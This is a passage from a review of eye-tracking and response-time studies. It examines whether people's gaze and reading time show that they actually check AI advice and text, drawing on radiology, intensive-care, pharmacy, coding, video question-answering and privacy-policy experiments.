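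The distance limit is just as uncertain. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* describes an experiment in which people saw chest X-rays for 300 ms, about the length of one fixation. Their detection rate halved when the nodule was five degrees from where they were looking, but they still found some, so readers can sometimes see a nodule outside the 2.8-degree circle. Van De Luecht and Reed (2021), in *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, list limits from one to three degrees in the studies they reviewed. A wider circle reclassifies some search errors as recognition or decision errors, even though the reader did nothing differently.

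The share of each type of error also depends on the task. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, decision errors are the most common kind on chest X-rays but were a fairly small share of errors in a study of lung CT scans, which show the chest in thin slices. In a virtual flight through the colon, most misses were recognition errors and search errors hardly occurred. We therefore can't assume that people looked at 70 per cent of the errors they miss in AI output.

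### Long looks that end in a miss

In *Detection or decision errors?*, Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004) found that radiologists often missed nodules they had more than glanced at. Seven experienced radiologists searched chest X-rays for 81 nodules and missed 27 per cent of them. The researchers tracked the eyes of four of the radiologists on a subset of 45 images with 33 nodules. These four had looked at every nodule they missed, for 3.1 seconds on average. In 65 per cent of the misses, they had looked for more than a second, which the researchers took as long enough for recognition.

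The radiologists looked about twice as long at the nodules they reported as at those they missed. Part of that difference could be time spent after finding a nodule, since they had to mark its position and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. The missed nodules were not measurably smaller, fainter or more blurred than the detected ones. Manning and colleagues suspect that the radiologists mistook them for normal anatomy, an error that a longer look at the same spot might not correct.

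Radiologists also looked at missed nodules for longer than at healthy tissue. When they correctly decided that a place contained no nodule, they took less than a second 80 per cent of the time. A place dismissed after a long look is therefore more likely to contain a nodule than one dismissed after a short look. If 5 of every 100 places that a radiologist examines and dismisses contain a nodule, these figures imply that the radiologist would look for more than a second at about three of the five and at 19 of the 95 healthy places. About 15 per cent of the places dismissed after a long look would then contain a nodule, compared with 2 per cent of those dismissed after a short one.

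Van De Luecht and Reed report that readers' performance improved by 16 per cent in a study that gave them a second look at the image, with feedback based on where their gaze had dwelt. A later section covers models that other researchers have trained to predict radiologists' errors from their gaze.

However, the average time readers spent looking at a missed nodule varies greatly between studies. In one comparison in Van De Luecht and Reed's review, it was 0.31 seconds when readers expected many of the images to contain nodules, a tenth of Manning's figure. Under the 600 ms limit, the average miss would count as a recognition error in that study and a decision error in Manning's. A safe minimum looking time from one study might be useless in the other.

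Radiologists rarely find a nodule without looking near it. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported on a study of lung CT scans in which radiologists' gaze had come within 50 pixels of 990 of the 992 nodules they detected. Yet individual radiologists recognised only 47 to 83 per cent of the nodules their gaze had covered.

### The gorilla in the lung scan

People can also miss something obvious because they are looking for something else. Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung CT scans for nodules, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into five slices of the last scan. Twenty of them didn't notice it, although people spotted it easily under other conditions.

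The radiologists who missed the gorilla spent nearly six seconds on the five slices, and their gaze rested on the gorilla for an average of 329 ms. Missing it after looking for that long is a typical recognition error by Kundel's limits. It is also hard to believe that they recognised a gorilla and decided not to mention it. The eye-tracking data are therefore clearer evidence of looking without seeing than the click logs from the spacecraft experiments.

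Radiologists have objected that, because gorillas don't occur in lungs, the experiment provides little evidence about whether they miss medical findings that they know are possible. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a later review, found five radiology studies of this kind, some of which used unexpected findings that matter to patients, such as a large breast mass. Someone who checks an AI summary for wrong figures could similarly read the wrong company's name without noticing the error. An experimenter who plants only wrong figures and tells people to look for them won't learn how often this happens.

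### Unsafe advice in intensive care

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, studied 19 intensive-care doctors who wore eye-tracking glasses in a hospital simulation suite, with a mannequin as the patient. In each scenario, the doctors examined a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed a fictional AI system's recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and the doctors could change their doses.

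Some recommendations were deliberately extreme and unsafe. In those scenarios, the doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen, compared with 704 when the advice was safe (p = 0.002). An extreme dose is easy to notice, so many of the extra fixations may have come after a doctor had already seen that something was wrong.

The number of fixations didn't correlate with how far the advice moved a doctor's prescription. Even perfect data might not show a simple relationship, because doctors may look closely at a recommendation either to follow it or because they doubt it. The sample was also small. With 19 independent observations, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Repeated scenarios add some information, but less than the same number of new doctors would.

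Explanations drew an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference too small for this study to distinguish from chance. Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all of the increase in fixations on the AI screen to the recommendation itself. But if these averages are for each explanation, the four explanations together received 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or about 30 per cent. The doctors also had little to gain from rereading the explanations, which were identical for a given patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe and so contained no clue that the dose was wrong.

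Attention to the explanations also did not correlate with how useful the doctors said they were. Nagendran and colleagues see this as a reason not to rely on self-reports alone. However, fixation counts are hard to compare across explanations because some were mostly text and others mostly graphics. A paragraph takes more fixations to read than a simple chart, even if the chart is more useful. The team also corrected the gaze data for how much of the doctor's view each surface filled. The section on layout discusses this correction.

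Fixations on the AI screen can't show that doctors verified the advice, because the independent evidence was on the chart, the monitor and the mannequin. A more relevant measure is whether doctors looked back at these after seeing an unsafe dose.

AI output can also draw a person's gaze before they have decided to check anything. In a colonoscopy, a doctor steers a camera through the bowel, and some systems mark possible growths on the live video. *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy* (2026) found that false prompts drew the doctor's gaze in 533 of 817 cases. A typical prompt was visible for about a quarter of a second, but where the researchers could time the whole response, it occupied the doctor's attention for a median of 1.1 seconds. Doctors may have spent that time ruling out a growth or just getting back to what they were doing. Boxes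 on still X-rays raise a related problem of layout. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues tested such boxes with three radiologists in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026).

### Pharmacists comparing pills

Before dispensing a medicine, pharmacists compare the pills in the bottle with the drug on the prescription. In a randomised trial, 30 pharmacists each compared 200 photographs of filled bottles with reference images while a webcam tracked their eyes. They had AI help with half of the photographs. Fifteen pharmacists saw ticks and crosses that showed whether the AI judged the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line to match. The other 15 also saw a histogram of the AI's certainty.

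In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (2025), pharmacists with AI help made 19 to 26 per cent of their fixations on the AI panels, which lowered the share on the photographs. Fixations on the filled bottle averaged 4.4 per comparison without help, 4.3 with ticks alone and 5.1 with the histogram, so the lower share may not mean that pharmacists checked less.

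In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), pharmacists looked at both photographs for longer when the AI was wrong. Median dwell time on the filled bottle was 1.30 seconds with wrong advice and 0.81 seconds with correct advice, and on the reference image it was 0.54 and 0.41 seconds. However, 16 of the 18 comparisons with wrong advice were false alarms about correctly filled bottles, and the AI approved the wrong pill in only two. A false alarm gives the pharmacist a reason to look again, so the longer dwell times may not mean that pharmacists look longer when the AI approves the wrong pill.

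The accuracy results separate the two kinds of mistake. Each figure is the percentage of correct decisions.

| Situation | No AI help | Ticks only | Ticks and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pill, AI rejects it | 81.2 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| Wrong pill, AI approves it | 81.2 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Right pill, AI approves it | 94.6 | 99.2 | 94.1 |
| Right pill, AI rejects it | 94.6 | 81.2 | 86.2 |
| All comparisons | 91.3 | 94.2 | 93.1 |

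The figures without AI help are for all wrong or all right pills, and come from a different set of images. Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists against advice to approve a wrong pill, but the apparent protection rests on a difference of two decisions. Each group had 15 pharmacists who made two such decisions each. One group got 25 of the 30 right (83.3 per cent) and the other got 23 (76.7 per cent).

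The histogram group had a longer median dwell time on the filled bottle than the ticks-only group (0.92 seconds versus 0.80), yet decided faster on average in all four situations. On false alarms, for instance, they took 7.6 seconds and the ticks-only group took 9.3. A researcher who measured only decision time would think the histogram group checked less, but might think they checked more after seeing the dwell times. The histogram group was also about seven years younger, which may partly explain their speed.

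The median dwell times on all the areas add up to about two seconds, less than half the time a typical decision took. The webcam may have missed some gaze, and pharmacists may have looked at the buttons or away from the screen. The analysis also excluded unusually long dwell times as probable measurement errors, and some of those may have come from the most careful checks.

We can't tell from these results whether longer looking led to better decisions, because the eye-tracking paper compares dwell times by the kind of help and by whether the advice was right, but not by whether the pharmacist was right. The researchers also lowered the AI's accuracy from 98.5 to 79 per cent to get enough errors to study. Pharmacists might check less if errors were as rare as usual. In a search experiment that Brunyé and colleagues describe, people found about 93 per cent of targets when half the displays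 contained one, but only 70 per cent when one display in a hundred did.

### An evidence card for chest X-rays

Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, measured how often people look back and forth between the AI's advice and the evidence, which the studies of doctors and pharmacists did not. Their 56 participants were medical students on clinical placements, junior doctors and senior doctors. Each judged 24 chest X-rays for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, with a recommendation from a simulated AI system beside the image. The advice was right for 18 images and wrong for six, and participants didn't know how reliable it was.

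Half of the participants had a button labelled "View evidence", which opened a card. The card named a region of the X-ray to check and described what to look for, such as a blunted angle where the diaphragm meets the ribs. It didn't give a further diagnosis or a confidence score, or mark the image. The experiment also varied whether the case description stressed the danger of a mistake, but this made no significant difference to gaze.

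With wrong advice, the two groups compared as follows.

| Average per image, wrong advice | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions between advice and image | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Transitions per second | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Dwell time on the image | 4.26 s | 5.12 s |
| Correct rejections of the advice | 51.2% | 56.5% |

With the card, clinicians made 2.5 more transitions and looked at the image for 0.86 seconds longer. Both differences were smaller when the advice was correct. In the statistical model, which uses a logarithmic scale, dwell time on the image was about 24 per cent longer with the card when the advice was wrong (e^0.215 ≈ 1.24) and 13 per cent longer when it was right (e^0.121 ≈ 1.13).

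The share of decision time that people spent on the image didn't change with the card, and was close to two-thirds in both groups. Dividing the average number of transitions by their rate suggests that decisions took longer with the card, about 7.8 seconds compared with 6.6 seconds without it.

The difference in correct rejections is small. Each group made 168 decisions with wrong advice. The group without the card got 86 right, and the group with it got 95 right. If these decisions were independent, the data would be consistent with anything from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 16. Han and colleagues don't claim that the card improved diagnosis.

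Both groups were also close to the 50 per cent that guessing would produce. The participants looked at the image for four or five seconds, moved between it and the advice six to nine times, and still accepted wrong advice almost half the time. Some of the advice counted as wrong may have been right, because the correct answers came from the image collection's own labels, not an independent diagnosis. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to treat transitions between image and advice as proof of successful checking.

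### How much the card explains

Han and colleagues interpret the extra transitions and dwell time as consistent with people checking the evidence more. But the card told people where on the X-ray to look, so at least some of the extra looking may have come from following that instruction. Following it can be a good way to check, though it doesn't show that people had become more sceptical of the AI. A card that pointed to an irrelevant part of the lung might have produced just as much looking.

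Participants also didn't open the card often. The researchers logged whether a participant zoomed in, inspected part of the image or opened the card, and we can reconstruct the counts for wrong advice from their percentages.

| Wrong advice | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with a logged check | 48 | 63 |
| Correct after a logged check | 29 (60%) | 42 (67%) |
| Decisions without a logged check | 120 | 105 |
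| Correct without a logged check | 57 (48%) | 53 (50%) |

Participants opened the card in at most 63 of the 168 decisions. If all the extra transitions came from those decisions, each would have had about 6.6 more transitions than usual, double the normal number. That is possible, but the button may also have reminded people to check even when they didn't press it. The groups may also have differed from the start, since 15 of the 28 people with the card were students, compared with 11 of the 28 without it.

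Decisions with a logged check were correct more often, but people who already doubted the advice had more reason to check, as with the medical students' drug references. People without a logged check may still have examined the X-ray carefully by eye.

The comparison between correct and wrong advice has a more serious problem, because every participant saw the same six X-rays with wrong advice and the same 18 with correct advice. People made more transitions and looked longer when the advice was wrong, but those six images may have been harder to read. The researchers had picked images for which the opposite diagnosis would seem plausible. They adjusted for their own rough rating of difficulty, but acknowledge that this can't fully separate the effect of the image from that of the advice.

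The same problem affects the pharmacist trial, where the AI's mistakes were real. A photograph that misleads an image-recognition system may also be hard for a person to interpret, so a pharmacist who looks longer hasn't necessarily noticed a mistake in the advice.

The comparison between people with and without the card is sounder, because both groups saw the same images with the same advice. But the card may have made more difference when the advice was wrong because those images were harder. Separating the two explanations would require showing each X-ray with correct advice to half of the participants and with wrong advice to the other half. Any remaining difference in gaze would then come from the advice and how it fitted the image.

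### Transitions compared with dwell time

A doctor has to look at the X-ray to make a diagnosis, with or without AI advice, so several seconds of dwell time on the image don't show that the doctor checked the advice against it. Transitions between the advice and the image are a more specific sign of comparison. Dwell time on the source is more informative in the contract example, where the worker has little other reason to look at it.

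The number of transitions can still rank people wrongly. A radiologist might study the X-ray for five seconds, decide that there is no fluid, then glance at the advice and overrule it, making only one transition. A less confident colleague might go back and forth eight times and then defer to the AI. The advice was only a yes-or-no judgement, which is easy to remember after one look, so repeated looks at it probably reflect hesitation as well as comparison. Han and colleagues accept that frequent switching can come from uncertainty, difficulty or a demanding interface.

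Gaze transitions are more informative when the AI output contains more than a reader can hold in mind. An engineer checking code against a long prompt has to keep looking back, as does someone comparing a two-page summary with a contract. The transitions measured should also be between the items the reader needs to compare. The pharmacists' crucial task was to compare the two photographs, so moves between a photograph and the AI panel would have been a poor substitute.

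The order of looking also matters, and dwell times and transition counts don't capture it. Someone who examines the evidence before seeing the advice can form an independent opinion. The pharmacists' first fixation was on the ticks and crosses in about 42 per cent of comparisons with AI help, so they often knew the AI's advice before they had examined either photograph.

Researchers could learn more from all these measures by using a smaller area of interest. Han and colleagues treated the whole X-ray as one area, so a participant could have spent five seconds on the upper lungs while the fluid lay at the bottom. If researchers marked the place that settles the diagnosis, they could sort cases where people accepted wrong advice as Kundel sorted missed nodules, by whether the person never looked there, looked briefly, or looked for a long time and still agreed with the AI. An evidence card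 might help those who never look at the right place, but it would probably do less for people who look there and misjudge what they see.

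## Reading time with AI text and advice, measured by gaze or by clock

Most studies of how people use AI use software timestamps, not eye trackers. Timestamps are more useful for text than for an X-ray, because reading has a fairly well-known top speed. Someone who accepts a long answer within a few seconds can't have read it all. Longer times are harder to interpret, partly because different clocks measure different things.

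### What the clock includes

| Measure | Starts when | Stops when | What else it can include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on screen | the answer appears | the answer leaves the screen | absence, work on something else |
| Time to accept | the suggestion appears | the person accepts it | thinking about something else |
| Response time | the question or advice appears | the person submits a decision | choosing and typing the response |
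| Task time | the task begins | the person hands in the result | writing prompts, waiting, making corrections |

Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still generating it. Suppose an answer takes 40 seconds to appear, and a worker accepts it 20 seconds after the last word. Timing from the last word gives 20 seconds, and timing from the first word gives 60. The worker may have been reading all along, so only the 60-second figure is a safe upper limit on reading time.

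The clock also keeps running while the worker is on the phone. Researchers can stop it when the mouse has been still for a minute, but that can also leave out time the worker spends checking the answer against a printed contract.

### A minimum time for reading

In *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), Brysbaert combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute on average. Most read between 175 and 300. *Does reading speed matter?* reports that the fastest confirmed speed with comprehension is no more than 800 words per minute, reached in a laboratory where the words appeared one after another in the same place, so readers didn't have to move their eyes.

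| Reading speed | Words per minute | Time for 600 words |
|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the usual adult range | 175 | 206 s |
| Average | 238 | 151 s |
| Fast end of the usual adult range | 300 | 120 s |
| Laboratory maximum | 800 | 45 s |

A worker who accepts a 600-word answer 20 seconds after its first word appears would need to read 1,800 words per minute to finish it. An average reader would have read about 79 words in that time.

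Eye movements help explain the limit. Brysbaert quotes a rough estimate that a reader sees seven or eight letters clearly in each fixation and makes about four fixations a second. With five letters and a space per word, 600 words come to 3,600 characters, or about 510 fixations of seven characters each, but a reader can make only about 80 fixations in 20 seconds.

A person who spends very little time on an answer can't have read it all, but may still have checked part of it. A worker who only needs the notice period could find it in the answer within 20 seconds and compare it with the contract, if the contract is already open at the right clause. The minimum reading time should therefore be based only on the words that the person had to read.

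If the worker accepts the answer after 150 seconds, we know only that an average reader would have had time to read it once. Reading 1,500 words of the contract too would take more than six additional minutes.

Looking for errors can also be slower than ordinary reading. Some of the early speed tests that Brysbaert describes asked students to mark a word that didn't fit in each short paragraph. Students read about 309 words per minute on a test with easy text and obvious errors, but 212 and 154 on two tests with harder text. The psychologist Miles Tinker objected to the harder tests because students had to trade speed for accuracy, which suggests that the wrong words were hard to notice at normal speed. At 154 words per minute, a 600-word answer takes almost four minutes to read. That rate isn't a general proofreading speed, because part of the difference comes from the harder text and the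 time students spent marking words.

### Very fast answers in school tests

Researchers who study school tests have a similar problem, because a student who doesn't try can still guess the right answer. *What happens when test takers disengage* (2020), a brief from the American testing organisation NWEA, defines rapid guessing as answering too quickly to have understood the question. Accuracy changes abruptly at very short response times, which is some evidence that rapid guessing differs from ordinary problem-solving.

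Test researchers can use accuracy to set the response-time cut-off for guessing. For each question, they find the longest time at which students who answered that fast or faster scored no better than chance. They count anyone below the cut-off as guessing, but don't assume that everyone above it was trying.

The same idea could work for AI answers with seeded errors. Someone who accepts answers without reading them will accept wrong ones as often as correct ones. Suppose people who decide within 15 seconds accept 95 per cent of both the correct and the wrong answers, while people who take longer accept 95 per cent of the correct answers and 70 per cent of the wrong ones. A cut-off of 15 seconds would then identify decisions that show no sign of checking. It wouldn't explain why people made those decisions so quickly. Students also guess rapidly when a test gives them too little time, and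 workers with too many answers to check may rush for the same reason.

### Checking after accepting

The minimum reading time is a safe test only if people check the output before they accept it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that programmers using GitHub Copilot often accepted suggestions without checking them first. The study used the August 2022 version, which offered a line or a block of code whenever the programmer paused.

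Each of the 21 programmers worked on a task for up to about 20 minutes, then watched a recording of their screen. The software had divided the recording at events such as when a suggestion appeared or the programmer accepted one, and the programmers labelled what they had been doing in each segment. They chose from 12 activities, including writing new code, waiting for a suggestion, and thinking about or verifying one.

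Thinking about or verifying suggestions took up 22.4 per cent of the average session, more than any other activity. The share varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. It is probably better read as time spent considering suggestions, because running the code and looking up documentation, which both provide independent evidence of whether a suggestion is right, had their own labels. Each segment had only one label, so a programmer who did two things in it normally chose the one that took longer.

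In 61 segments, programmers said they had put off thinking about a suggestion until after they accepted it. Some wanted to see the code with colour highlighting, which Copilot's grey preview lacked, and others wanted to see what Copilot would suggest next. Programmers took an average of 3.25 seconds to accept these suggestions, or 15.21 seconds including the checking that followed. They later edited 53 per cent of these suggestions, compared with 18 per cent of those they had verified before accepting.

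Programmers sometimes returned even to suggestions they had checked before accepting, which raised the average time from 3.96 to 7.03 seconds. Similarly, the worker who accepts a 600-word answer after 20 seconds may paste it into a document and read it there. The log would show this only if it also recorded activity in the document.

Time on screen can also overestimate reading time. Copilot sometimes displayed a suggestion while the programmer was thinking about other code, and programmers accepted only 12 per cent of those suggestions.

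### Giving people more time

We can't tell from these times whether taking longer helps people catch errors, because people choose how long to take. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) set how long participants had.

In the first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course, using ten facts about each student, such as past failures and absences. An AI system's prediction appeared alongside the facts. After 15 practice cases, participants judged 36 students in four blocks, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. They couldn't move on early. Everyone saw the students in the same order, but the order of the time limits was random.

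In eight cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants disagreed with these wrong predictions 48 per cent of the time with 10 seconds to respond and 67 per cent with 25. The fitted increase was about one percentage point per second, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.1 to 1.8. This is good evidence that extra time can improve detection, though participants may have spent some of it waiting. Fifteen said they frequently used all the time available, and 32 said they did so occasionally, rarely or never.

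Extra time made little difference in the other 28 cases, where disagreement stayed near 10 per cent at every time limit. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong in seven of these cases. Participants disagreed with it in about three, so they can't have caught much more than 40 per cent of the seven errors on average, even if they never rejected a correct prediction. The reversed predictions contradicted evidence that participants had learned to read, while the AI's own mistakes were probably on students whose results were hard for anyone to predict.

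The second experiment, with 479 people, used only the AI's own predictions. The researchers withheld three useful facts from the AI so that participants had a chance to correct it. One group had 17.5 seconds for every student. Two other groups had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high, and one of these groups also saw the word "low" or "high". The table shows each group's accuracy when the AI was wrong and had low confidence.

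| Group | Time per student | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 25 s | 61.8% |
| AI prediction, same time for every student | 17.5 s | 36.4% |
| AI prediction, more time at low confidence | 25 s | 37.5% |
| AI prediction, more time and stated confidence | 25 s | 43.8% |

An extra 7.5 seconds by itself made almost no difference, but removing the AI's prediction made a large difference, even though people had the same 25 seconds. So participants had enough time to reach the right answer, but seeing a wrong prediction often stopped them. Stating the AI's confidence may have helped, but every group that saw it also got the adjusted times, so Rastogi and colleagues can't separate the two effects. Overall accuracy was between 61 and 62 per cent in every group.

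Extra time might work better before the advice appears. Rastogi and colleagues cite Park and colleagues, who made people spend longer on their decision before showing them the AI's prediction.

### Wrong answers make people take longer

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026) recorded how long people took and whether they looked at the source. Their 917 participants answered questions about news and history videos. Some had only the videos, while others could also ask a chatbot with access to the videos. For one group, the chatbot was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible wrong answers in the third.

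In that third round, participants who had not played the part of the video containing the answer were right only about 20 per cent of the time. Those who had played it did much better, but were still less accurate than people who had played it and had no chatbot, by 9 percentage points for short videos and 5 points for longer ones. As with the medical students' drug references, participants chose what to check, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The log also counted a segment as watched if more than half of it had played, whether or not anyone was looking.

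The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so we can see how wrong answers affected time. In the third round, people with the helpful chatbot finished 15 per cent faster than people without one when the videos were short, and 37 per cent faster when they were longer. People with the deceiving chatbot were 1.5 per cent slower than people without one on short videos and 24 per cent faster on longer ones. Some people evidently became suspicious and checked the video. On short videos, people asked the chatbot and then watched the relevant part in 15.7 per cent of cases with the deceiving chatbot, compared with 7.9 per cent with the helpful one.

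Some of the extra time therefore probably came after people had noticed a problem, as in the experiments on wrong computer diagnoses. Self-reported confidence wouldn't have identified the errors, since it averaged about 4.5 out of 5 with or without a chatbot, even when the chatbot was deceiving people.

### Longer looks at longer messages

An eye tracker excludes time when the reader isn't looking at the text, but the writing itself still affects how long people look. When 13 people read AI-generated and human-written passages in a 2025 experiment, their fixations differed between the two kinds of text, and also between authors. People read fiction faster, at 260 words per minute, which Brysbaert attributes to its shorter words. If people look longer at a chatbot's report than at a colleague's, the chatbot may have used longer words. To test whether people read AI text more carefully, researchers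 should show the same text with different authorship labels, as they have done with code.

An assistant's messages can also differ in length. In *When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026), 72 people used a chat assistant in a mock online shop. In some tasks it only recommended products, and in others it added them to the cart, applied coupons and chose the shipping. For about half the participants, it also explained each choice and previewed what it would do.

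People looked at the chat for 4.7 seconds longer with the explanations and previews when the assistant only made recommendations, and the increase was larger when it acted. The average person reads about 19 words in 4.7 seconds, so the added text could account for the first increase even if nobody read more carefully.

Two of the experiment's measures were closer to checking. After the assistant changed something, people who had seen a preview looked at the cart or its controls a third of a second sooner. They also moved their gaze between the chat and the controls about 30 per cent less often when the assistant acted. The researchers interpret these results as more efficient verification. But people who have seen a preview know where to look next, and fewer gaze shifts could equally mean less checking. The researchers didn't plant any errors in the assistant's actions, so the experiment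 can't show which explanation is right.

Tasks took about 26 seconds less when the assistant acted, but it also did much of the clicking. People were more likely to reverse its choices in these tasks, perhaps partly because when the assistant only makes a recommendation, people who dislike it can ignore it and have nothing to undo. The paper's ratings need particular caution because one reported average is 5.18 on a scale that ends at 5.

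### Wrong instructions beside a correct manual

Rejc's (2026) master's thesis, *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, tested an assistant with deliberately planted errors. Eighteen people wore augmented-reality headsets, which display images over the real surroundings, while they mixed coloured water on a laboratory machine. The headset showed a language model's instructions in a chat window, next to a manual that was always correct. In the first of three tasks, the assistant gave wrong instructions for three of the 16 steps. Eleven people followed at least one wrong instruction, and the group followed 21 of the 54 they received in total.

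Across the three tasks, people who reported more trust in the AI looked less at the manual (a correlation of −0.33) and more at the chat (0.29). Both results are less certain than their p-values suggest, because the analysis seems to have treated each person's three tasks as independent.

People who reported more trust also followed more of the wrong instructions. But Rejc measured this trust after the task, when some people had already caught the assistant making mistakes. Before the task, average trust was 3.14 out of 5 among people who went on to follow a wrong instruction and 2.98 among those who didn't. Afterwards, the averages were 2.92 and 2.17. Most of the gap therefore appeared during the task, probably because noticing the errors reduced people's trust.

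Time spent looking at the manual had almost no correlation with following the errors (−0.10), although with so few people the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4. People who followed at least one wrong instruction looked at the manual for longer, 333 seconds on average compared with 289 for the others. They may have returned to it after a wrong step left them stuck, or spent that time on the 13 steps that the assistant got right.

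Time spent looking at the chat window is ambiguous too, because the assistant also read its answers aloud. A participant could listen to a wrong instruction while looking at the correct one in the manual. A more useful measure would count gaze on the matching step in the manual after the assistant gave a wrong instruction and before the participant acted on it.

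## How layout, visibility and tracker error change the measures

Showing a contract in a larger window can make people look at it for longer without making them more careful. The display determines how much there is to look at and how long it stays in view. The tracker also adds measurement errors, some of which depend on the display.

### Size, wording and position

Advertising researchers have known for almost a century that larger objects attract more attention. Peschel and Orquin (2013), in *A review of the findings and theories on surface size effects*, found 19 eye-tracking studies on the subject, most of them about print advertisements. People were more likely to look at larger objects and looked at them for longer, but looking time did not grow in proportion to size. In one study, people looked at half-page advertisements for 74 per cent as long as full-page ones. People leafing through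 a magazine aren't searching for errors, so the exact figures may not apply to checking AI output.

The amount of text also affects looking time, as with the shopping assistant's longer messages, and AI tools put more on the screen. In *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, people reading dental X-rays looked at the software's interface for a median of 5.5 seconds with AI and 2.3 seconds without it. Their time on the X-ray didn't change significantly.

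According to *When information security depends on font size*, items that stand out from their neighbours attract the eye and hold it for longer. Highlighting makes an item stand out, so it may have added looking time in the AI-label experiment on code review.

People read text differently depending on where it is on the screen, even when the content is comparable. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), Chang, Gomez and colleagues recorded 59 crowd workers through their webcams as they questioned chatbots. Some tasks showed two answers side by side, and the software chose at random which models wrote them. People read the left answer faster than the right one. On the right they concentrated on the opening words, and on the left they looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the next few. Webcam error may differ between the two sides of a screen, which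 could explain part of this. Even so, a study that always puts the AI's advice on the left and the source on the right can't separate the effect of content from that of position.

Length also affected how often people looked back. They reached the end of short answers quickly and returned to earlier text, but spent more of their time on the early part of long answers. An analyst who counts revisits as a sign of checking would therefore tend to find more checking of short answers.

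### Dividing gaze by area, words or time

A common correction for size divides an area's share of the gaze by its share of the view:

ratio = share of gaze ÷ share of view

An area's score is its share of the gaze divided by its share of the view. We would expect a score of 1 if the gaze landed at random. An area that fills 20 per cent of the view and gets 30 per cent of the gaze scores 1.5, and one that fills 5 per cent and gets 20 per cent scores 4.

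Nagendran and colleagues used this correction for the intensive-care doctors who saw safe and unsafe AI advice. The ratios were 12.5 for the vital-signs monitor, 6.5 for the AI screen, 1.6 for the paper chart and 1.3 for the mannequin used as the patient. A monitor shows several changing numbers in a small space, while much of a patient's body gives little information about the dose. The doctors therefore did not necessarily examine the monitor about eight times as carefully as the chart.

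The maximum ratio also depends on the size of the area. Someone who never looks away from an area gives it a ratio of 20 if it fills 5 per cent of the view, but only 2 if it fills half. The doctors wore a forward-facing camera, so a chart would fill more of the view when they bent over it to read, which would lower its maximum ratio. They blinked about 6 times a minute when looking at the chart and 20 times when looking at the AI screen. People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the chart may have received some of their closest reading despite its low ratio.

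The four explanations on the AI screen also show that dividing by area removes the effect of size but not the effect of text. The explanation that listed influential training examples was heavy on text and had the highest ratio, 6.1, yet doctors rated it the least useful, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. The one that ranked the patient data by importance was mostly graphical and had the lowest ratio, 3.3.

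Dividing looking time by area can reverse the bias it is meant to remove. The half-page advertisements got 74 per cent as much looking time as the full-page ones on 50 per cent of the area, so they score 48 per cent higher after the correction (0.74 ÷ 0.5 = 1.48). A better baseline is how people look at the same display when they have no reason to check it. If people who read only to learn the terms spend 30 per cent of their looking time on the contract, and people who check the summary spend 45 per cent, the contract's size can't explain the difference.

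Dividing by the number of words has a similar problem, because people who check something rarely need every word. Suppose a worker opens a 400-word page of the contract for 10 seconds and spends 8 of them on the 25-word notice clause. The average for the page is 25 milliseconds per word, which looks like careless skimming. The average for the clause is 320 milliseconds per word, slower than an average reader's 252. To interpret either average, the analyst has to know which words the worker needed to check and allow for some words being harder than others.

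Researchers can also divide the time someone looked at an item by the time it was visible. If a contract clause is on the screen for 10 seconds and a worker looks at it for 5, the score is 50 per cent. But if the worker then leaves the clause on the screen for another 90 seconds while writing an email, the score for the same check falls to 5 per cent.

### Text that is hidden, late or in another window

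Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026), in *Designing for Understanding*, gave 48 people the same privacy policy of about 2,000 words in one of three layouts. Participants thought they were testing a new social media site.

| Layout | Average dwell time |
|---|---|
| Continuous text to scroll through | 7.97 s |
| Sections collapsed under titles, with one-sentence previews | 6.21 s |
| Sections collapsed under titles | 5.88 s |

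These seem to be averages for each of the policy's nine sections, because the p-values imply several hundred observations rather than 48. If so, people looked at the whole policy for about a minute, while an average reader would need more than eight minutes to read it.

Collapsing the sections cut average dwell time by a quarter, but the layouts did not differ significantly in how well people answered questions about the policy. With about 16 people per layout, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The dwell time averages are also unstable because a few people read for far longer than the rest. In the follow-up tests, dwell time was significantly lower with previews than without them, even though average dwell time was higher with previews.

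Across all layouts, people who looked longer tended to answer more questions correctly (a correlation of 0.33). Dwell time was therefore a partial indicator of who had understood the text, even though layout changed dwell time without measurably affecting understanding. People rated their own carefulness at about 5 out of 10 in every layout.

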